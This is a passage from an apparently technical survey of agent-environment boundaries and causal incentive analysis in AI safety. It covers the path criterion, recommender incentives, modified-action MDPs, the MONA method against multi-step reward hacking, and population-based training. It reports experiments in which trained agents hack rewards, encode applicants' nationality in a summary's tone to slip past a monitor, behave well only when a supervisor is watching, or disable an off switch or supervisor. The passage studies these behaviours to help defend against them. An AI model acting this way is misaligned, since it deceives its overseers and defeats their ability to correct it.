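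Wyeth and Hutter's test environment copies the agent's action, so an agent that outputs 0 or 1 receives the same digit as its percept. AIXI's own model learns this whatever the actions are. But Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, the joint model never fully learns it. The probability it assigns to the correct digit is below 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, and the probability it assigns to the entire correct sequence of percepts shrinks to zero.

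The failure occurs only if the sequence of actions is uncomputable and the model's probabilities are left unnormalised. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce an uncomputable sequence of actions. The probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the joint model learn every deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. In the copying environment, the missing probability must therefore go to the sequence ending rather than to the wrong digit. Whether rescaling also helps with random environments is an open question.

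AIXI can learn the copying environment whatever the actions are, because it doesn't have to predict them. A joint model must predict the actions too, so it can lose this guarantee when none of its hypotheses describes the process that produces them. These results don't show that joint prediction works badly in practice.

One solution is to enlarge the agent's set of hypotheses until it includes the agent itself. Researchers have done this with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. It sometimes answers at random, which avoids paradoxes. Wyeth and Hutter think this neatly resolves the problems they describe. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles, and a related device of their own, to construct agents that satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. These agents are still uncomputable, and they must all share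 the same oracle, which Meulemans and colleagues admit amounts to agreement in advance.

### Models of the environment, the agent and both together

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three things that a "world model" might describe:

| Model | Takes as given | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Any future actions | Observations |
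| Agent | Any future observations | Actions |
| Joint | Nothing | The actions and observations that actually occur |

Each model groups histories into states. Two histories belong to the same state if they lead to the same predictions, so the number of states depends on what the model has to predict.

In Baltieri and colleagues' example, the environment contains a hidden bit. The agent can *reset* it, which sets it by a fair coin toss, or *hold* it, which leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. Suppose one reading in five is wrong. After a reset and a reading of 1, the bit is 1 with probability 0.8. If the agent keeps holding and keeps reading 1, the probability rises to 0.94, then 0.985, and keeps rising without ever reaching 1. Each value gives a different prediction for the next reading, so the environment model needs infinitely many states.

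Now suppose that a simple controller chooses the actions. It resets, holds once, sometimes holds a second time, and then resets again. The joint process has only five states. For example, if the controller holds a second time only when the reading after the first hold is 1, the states are:

- about to reset
- about to hold for the first time, after a reading of 0 or after a reading of 1 (two states)
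- about to hold for the second time, after readings of 0 then 1 or of 1 then 1 (two states)

The joint model is much simpler because it leaves out everything the controller never does. For example, after three readings of 1 in a row, the environment model predicts that a third hold would give another 1 with probability 0.79, while the joint model has no prediction for a third hold. Baltieri and colleagues also define a *support-restricted* environment model, in which every action the agent never takes counts as a failure and leads to a single extra state. They prove that the joint model determines this restricted model, which has six states in the example.

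The joint model doesn't determine the full environment model. If the box containing the bit were rigged to explode on the third hold, the joint process would be exactly the same, because the controller never holds a third time. Someone deciding whether to hold a third time would want to know about the explosives, but couldn't learn about them from any record of the controller's behaviour. Similarly, a perfect joint model of a mouse that always goes right includes its 0.70 chance of cheese, but not the 0.30 chance it would have if it went left.

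Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact representation learned from an agent's own behaviour may describe only how that agent and its environment behave together. Such a representation could predict the agent's usual experience perfectly and still be useless for evaluating a new plan, which matters for researchers who look for world models inside neural networks.

### An agent made of the world's own cells

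In the models so far, the agent's actions are symbols in a sequence, but the agent itself is not part of the environment's state. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes it part of that state. One suitable environment, the paper suggests, is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet the grid can simulate any computer.

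An agent in such a world is an *automaton* that occupies a finite set of cells. The modeller specifies which cells serve as its inputs, outputs and internal state. The world's ordinary rules update that state and produce the agent's actions, so no action comes from outside the world.

Lewandowski and colleagues give a condition under which this arrangement matches the usual picture of an agent and its environment. For some number of steps, the input cells must be exactly the boundary through which the surroundings can affect the internal cells. The automaton is then equivalent to a policy with memory acting on a partly observed environment.

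Influence in the Game of Life travels at most one cell per step. The outside cells that can affect a 10 × 10 block within one step form a ring of 44, and within two steps the number rises to 96. If the modeller counted only the cells along the left side as inputs, the condition would fail, because cells on the other three sides could also affect the block.

Unlike AIXI, this agent is always smaller than its world, and its finite memory limits what it can do. For example, an automaton with 20 internal cells has about a million possible states, so it can't wait through two million steps of unchanging input and then give a signal.

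The construction doesn't solve Emmy's problem. The starting pattern of the grid determines everything the automaton does. To ask what would have happened if it had produced a different output, the modeller has to intervene from outside the world and change some cells.

### Whether any of these works finds the interface

None of these works derives the interface between agent and environment from a description of the world alone. Meulemans and colleagues, like Wyeth and Hutter, start from a sequence of symbols already labelled as actions or percepts. A joint model could predict the sequence without the labels, but the agent needs them to know which symbols to maximise over when it chooses. Baltieri and colleagues start by defining the interface as a set of actions and a set of observations. Their joint process has no inputs, so nothing in it identifies either set as the agent's.

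*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges a similar symmetry. It also fixes the actions and sensor values in advance, and it calls an agent a good regulator if, from suitable starting points, the agent and its environment together stay within some set of good states. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C qualifies. Apart from a technical choice about timing, the definition is symmetric between agent and environment, so we could equally say that the room regulates the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the observer supplies the choice of which half is the agent and what its goal is, but that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

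Lewandowski and colleagues come closest to a test, since their condition can rule out a proposed boundary, but far too many boundaries meet it. A block of blank cells with the right ring around it meets the condition, just as every group of variables in a causal graph has a Markov blanket.

Lewandowski and colleagues' measure of *interactivity* might narrow the options for where to draw the boundary. It measures how much knowing an automaton's past shortens the shortest description of its future behaviour. A block that stays blank would score close to zero, because its future is trivial to describe even without knowing its past. However, they use the measure to compare learning algorithms whose boundary is already fixed, not to search for boundaries. The measure is also uncomputable in general, so a search would have to approximate it.

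An agent inside the world has some evidence that an outside observer lacks, because it can compare the symbols it encounters with the results of its own planning. A symbol that always matches what the agent has just decided is a good candidate for the agent's action. But in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twin's moves would pass this test just as well as the agent's own.

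## How a wrong decision variable produces a wrong incentive analysis

A modeller who can't tell where an agent's outputs begin may mark the wrong variable as the decision. This matters most in incentive analysis, which uses a diagram to predict what an agent will try to influence. Researchers have used such predictions to argue that particular AI designs are safe, and some of those arguments depend heavily on the choice of decision variable.

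### The path criterion

Most of this work relies on the path criterion from *Agent Incentives*, which came up in the actor-critic case. Under the full criterion, a single-decision diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to X and on to a utility variable.

If there is a path, the graph "admits" the incentive, meaning that at least one model with that graph has it, though the modeller's own may not. If there is no path, no model with that graph has the incentive, whatever its probabilities. To check a specific model, the modeller compares the agent's expected utility under an optimal policy with what it would be if X alone behaved as though the agent had chosen differently. The model has the incentive if the two differ for every optimal policy.

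For the mouse on the ice, the two figures are 0.70 and 0.30, so the mouse has an incentive to control its position. If the ice is so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to land on either side, both figures are 0.5 and the incentive disappears, even though the arrows are the same.

The criterion excludes side effects. The mouse leaves paw prints wherever it goes, but it has no incentive to control them, because no path leads from the prints to the cheese. The criterion also doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger.

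The result of an incentive analysis depends on which variable is labelled the decision. In the model of the mouse that follows its nose, arrows run from the cheese's location to smell, from smell to choice, from choice to the mouse's position, and from position to eating. Another arrow runs directly from the cheese's location to eating. The table keeps these arrows and the utility fixed and changes only which variable has the decision label.

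| Variable marked as the decision | Variables it may be useful to control on the way to eating |
|---|---|
| Cheese's location | Smell, choice and position |
| Smell | Choice and position |
| Choice | Position |
| Position | None |

In a chain like this, a modeller who picks a decision variable too far from the utility will give the agent incentives it doesn't have, and one who picks a variable too close will miss incentives it does have. The first row fits a person who hides the cheese and wants the mouse to find it, so a modeller who used that row for the mouse would give the mouse that person's incentives. The last row assumes the mouse can put itself in any square, so a modeller who used it would miss the mouse's interest in where it lands.

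A wrong arrow can be just as damaging, even when the diagram fits all the records. Suppose the floor is dry, so the mouse always lands where it meant to. A diagram in which the choice directly causes eating, with position as a side effect, fits the data as well as the true one under every policy. Only the true diagram admits an incentive to control position. To tell the two diagrams apart, someone has to pick up the mouse and move it. *Agent Incentives* gives a similar pair of diagrams to show why every arrow needs a causal reading. The criterion can't correct either kind of error, because the analysis is descriptive and starts from a given causal graph, as Su (2026) puts it in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*.

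### A recommender that maximises predicted clicks

*Agent Incentives* applies the criterion to a system that recommends posts. In the first design, the system's utility is the user's clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to control opinions. For example, the system might show posts that provoke strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

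In the second design, the utility is the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the predicted clicks. According to the criterion, the system has no incentive to change opinions. It still has an incentive to choose posts with high predicted clicks, so it should recommend things people want to read.

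Kenton and colleagues object that this depends on how someone built the click model. Suppose new users click on 10% of calm posts and 8% of angry ones, but users who have already read a lot of angry posts click on 16% of the angry ones. If the developers fit the model to new users, it predicts the new users' rates, and the system recommends calm posts. If they fit it to records in which half the readers of angry posts had already read many other angry posts, it predicts 12% for angry posts, and the system recommends those instead.

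The second system recommends angry posts because they change people's opinions. If opinions had stayed the same, the records would have shown 8%, and the system would have chosen calm posts. In a mechanised graph, this dependence appears as a path from how people respond to posts, through how predicted clicks depend on posts, to the recommender's decision rule. The influence diagram leaves out mechanisms, so it is identical for the safe system and the unsafe one.

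*Agent Incentives* does warn that the model must predict what the original user would click on, and it suggests training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if offered on its own. The two papers therefore largely agree about which system is safe, and the objection is that nobody could tell which one it is from the diagram.

Kenton and colleagues interpret the hidden path as goal-directed influence on users, which is a stronger claim than the example supports. Changing the current user's mind still doesn't raise the current prediction. It can raise later predictions, but only if the developers refit the model to that user's clicks. Users see angry posts either way, so the practical concern remains even if "incentive" is the wrong word for it.

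Kenton and colleagues conclude from this example that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only when no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. This means that the way each chance or utility variable responds to its causes must stay the same when other mechanisms change. They think this assumption is often reasonable, and leave open whether the criterion can be extended to cases where it fails.

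The rule can also reveal a missing decision. Predicted clicks adapt to users' behaviour because a training process optimises them for accuracy, but the diagram leaves that process out. The critic-only diagram of the actor-critic system also breaks the rule, because it treats the actor as a chance variable even though the actor adapts to the critic.

### Chosen moves and executed moves

Sometimes only one arrow in the model is wrong. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, which gives a reward of 10, or a long route, which always gives a reward of 6. When the robot chooses the short route, there is a 0.6 probability that a fault replaces the move with a stop, which gives a reward of 0.

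| Variable treated as controlled | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed move | 10 | 6 | Short |
| Robot's choice | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 | 6 | Long |

The robot controls its choice, so the second row is right. The first row contains the same mistake the hiker makes when she counts "fording the creek" among her options.

The decision label also affects the robot's apparent incentives. Suppose the robot can repair the fault, which takes 1 off its total, and then take the short route, for a total of 9. If the modeller labels the robot's choice as the decision, repairing is the best option, because 9 is more than 6. If the modeller labels the executed move as the decision, repairing looks like a waste, because the short route already seems to give 10. Suppose the "fault" is instead a supervisor who stops the robot when it takes a risky shortcut. A modeller who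 labels the executed move as the decision will predict that the robot has no reason to disable the supervisor, when it actually gains 3 by doing so.

Some learning algorithms make the same error as this modeller, so the modeller's prediction is correct for them. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with *modified-action Markov decision processes*. These are ordinary reinforcement learning tasks plus a function that gives the probability of each executed action for a given state and policy. The function can represent a faulty motor, a safety constraint or a human who overrides the agent. Because it takes the whole policy as an input, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects what the agent would do in other states.

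They prove that standard algorithms respond to modifications in different ways:

- Methods that try out whole policies and keep those with the most reward, such as evolution strategies, take modifications fully into account. They can learn to avoid modifications or to defeat them.
- Q-learning ignores modifications. It learns the value of each executed action and assumes that its preferred action will always go through. A variant of another algorithm, Virtual Sarsa, does the same.
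- Empirical Sarsa takes future modifications into account but ignores any that affect the current action. In some tasks it has no stable solution.

In the table's example, Q-learning would settle on the short route and earn 4 on average, while evolution strategies would find the long route and earn 6. Empirical Sarsa would also pick the short route, because the fault affects the current move. But if the robot first had to choose which road to join, and the fault occurred only later, Empirical Sarsa would value the short road at 4 and join the long one.

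The convergence proofs for Q-learning and the two forms of Sarsa assume that the learner experiences every action in every state again and again. A supervisor who always blocks an action would violate that assumption.

Langlois and Everitt also ran an experiment in which the modification depends on the policy. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In the simulation, it gets a reward of 0 for completing the task properly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, the corresponding rewards are 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. In 10% of episodes, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose. All 100 training runs of each algorithm led to the same policy.

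| Algorithm | Setting chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% rule. An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would get 1.8. Evolution strategies do better by behaving well only when the supervisor is watching. Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four despite their low rewards, because the supervisor keeps catching them and can see that the reward has a flaw.

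Ignoring modifications isn't always safer. In one grid task, the agent can disable an off switch. In another, it can drink whisky, which gives a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two algorithms did the reverse.

A designer can sometimes get both right by choosing what to record as the action. If the training data record the move the agent chose before the whisky interfered, the drunken stumble becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid drinking. This works only when the modification depends solely on the agent's choice in that state, so it wouldn't work for the supervisor who simulates the whole policy.

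Kenton and colleagues redraw these tasks with separate variables for the agent's decision and the executed action. For an agent that responds optimally, an arrow then runs from the mechanism of the executed action to the agent's decision rule. Q-learning has no such arrow. If an experimenter makes the executed move random, so that the robot's choice has no effect, Q-learning still learns which executed moves earn the most reward, and still changes its choice when the rewards change. Oddly, the choice therefore fails their purpose test and doesn't count as a decision, while the executed move passes in a model that leaves out the choice. The supposedly wrong label, which treats the executed move as the decision, is thus the useful one for predicting what a Q-learner will prefer, although it still gives the wrong answer about how much reward the robot will get.

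### The MONA theorem

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the path criterion to support a training method that targets reward hacks spread over several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the sum of the current and later rewards. The paper's method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, adjusts each action to increase only the reward for that step plus an approval score. The score is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and it shouldn't depend on what actually happens later.

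According to the theorem, a MONA agent taking an action has an incentive to control only the state that the action leads to and the reward and approval for that step. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. The proof applies the path criterion to one action at a time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows run from the action through each later state to each later reward. In MONA, the later rewards are not utilities for the current action, and no arrows lead from them to any of that action's utilities.

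For ordinary agents, the theorem is worded more strongly than the criterion allows, because a path shows only that such an agent may have an incentive to control later rewards. The safety claim about MONA relies on the absence of a path, which rules that incentive out. A MONA agent can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step, because approval is one of its utilities.

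Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. The first two each had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model.

- *Writing tests, then code.* The model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but trivial to satisfy, and code that did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on the separate tests. They ran each method ten times.
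- *Reviewing loan applications.* The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer 100% of the time and cash flow only 70%. Ordinary training led the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. In one case, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor that looked for mentions of nationality hardly ever objected. When the researchers changed applicants' nationalities, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply and the MONA model's did not. They ran each method five times.
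- *Pushing boxes past a camera.* The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would end the episode. It could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes into the hole. Agents with a long planning horizon did this, and MONA agents did not.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the original researchers' released results for a neural-network version of the box task. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

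The result depends on how the overseer forms the approval score. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run, in which a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the loan decision. The outcome became the approval score, and the hidden nationality signals came back. The diagram for this variant has an extra path, from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval, so their return doesn't contradict the theorem.

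The objection to the recommender applies here too. Farquhar and colleagues describe that system as a special case of MONA in which approval is the only reward. An overseer who judges how useful an action will be has to know something about how the later steps work, and would judge differently if they worked differently. The approval's mechanism therefore responds to other mechanisms by design, which breaks Kenton and colleagues' rule. A MONA agent with a far-sighted overseer steers later states because the approval is meant to make it do so.

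The remaining safety argument is that the agent steers only towards results that the overseer expects and likes. This is valuable, but it relies on the overseer's understanding rather than on the missing path. Farquhar and colleagues give an example of how it could fail. If the overseer used a prediction market to score loan summaries, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without knowing about it.

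Heath tried replacing the overseer with two classifiers trained on past episodes, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. The best version produced no hacking but achieved the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It trained for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent may have avoided hacking only because it had learned very little.

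### When the decision is the whole policy

The proof of the MONA theorem treats each action as a separate decision, but training produces a policy that chooses all of them. *Agent Incentives* notes that a single-decision diagram can represent the choice of a policy. If the policy is the decision and the total reward is the utility, arrows run from the policy to every action, then to every later state and reward. Each of these states lies on a path from the policy to utility, so the diagram admits an incentive to control all of them.

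Suppose the camera task has two steps. In the first, the overseer gives the agent 0.5 for leaving the camera alone and 0 for blocking it. In the second, the agent can earn 1 if the camera is clear and 2 if it is blocked. Leaving the camera alone is better if we compare single actions, by 0.5 to 0, but blocking it is better if we compare whole policies, by 2 to 1.5.

The right diagram depends on which parts of the system adapt to which others. Suppose an experimenter raises the payoff after blocking the camera from 2 to 5 and retrains the agent, keeping the overseer's scores fixed. MONA's updates give the first action no credit for the second reward, so the agent should still leave the camera alone. One network chooses both actions, so training on the second step could alter the first by accident, but the method does not favour changes that raise later rewards. So for a single training run,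 it seems right to treat each action as a separate decision.

The answer changes if someone trains several agents and keeps the one with the highest total reward. This selection compares whole policies, so its decision variable is the policy, and it would favour an agent that blocks the camera. Tuning the training algorithm's settings to maximise total reward could have a similar effect. This is less of a concern for the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, who chose settings that worked for both methods and didn't tune them to a particular measure.

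*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already shown that selection can undo myopia. In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns a higher reward in the current round, but cooperating raises the reward available in the next. A myopic agent, trained only on its current reward, should therefore defect. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Although each learner was still trained only on its current reward, this process often produced agents that cooperated with their future selves.

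Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated recommender that was meant only to predict clicks. Users' interests shifted earlier, faster and further with population-based training than without it. Because the simulation was written so that recommendations would change users, the result shows only that selection can strengthen such effects, not how large they are in practice. The researchers also tested moving the learners between copies of the environment so that none of them benefited from its own earlier actions. This remedy worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

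So the theorem holds for MONA's own updates but not for a process that selects whole policies by their total reward. Even without such a process, a myopic agent may hack by accident. If the first step of a hack gives a high immediate reward, the agent will take it, and may then be able to take the second. A longer planning horizon also doesn't always lead to more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a task in which an agent that plans one step ahead gets the best possible total reward, 91, while one that plans two steps ahead gets −91.

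### Checks before trusting an incentive diagram

- Name the process that would change the marked variable if its consequences changed. It may be the running system, the training process or the people who choose between trained versions. Draw a separate diagram for each process that matters.
- Draw the chosen action and the executed action as separate variables if anything can come between them. Find out which of the two the learning algorithm records.
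- For each arrow that the conclusion relies on, and each arrow that the diagram leaves out, ask what would happen if someone set the first variable by hand.
- List every chance or utility variable whose behaviour somebody fitted, trained or designed. If its response to its causes would have been different in a world where other variables behaved differently, a missing path doesn't establish that an incentive is absent.
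- Count the decisions. The path criterion covers one, so a system with several agents, or one agent that acts repeatedly, needs a justification for treating the other decisions as fixed.
- Move the decision label one variable up and one variable down. If the answer changes, find evidence for the label before relying on the answer.
- Where retraining is cheap, change how a supposedly irrelevant variable affects later events, retrain the system and see whether it behaves differently.
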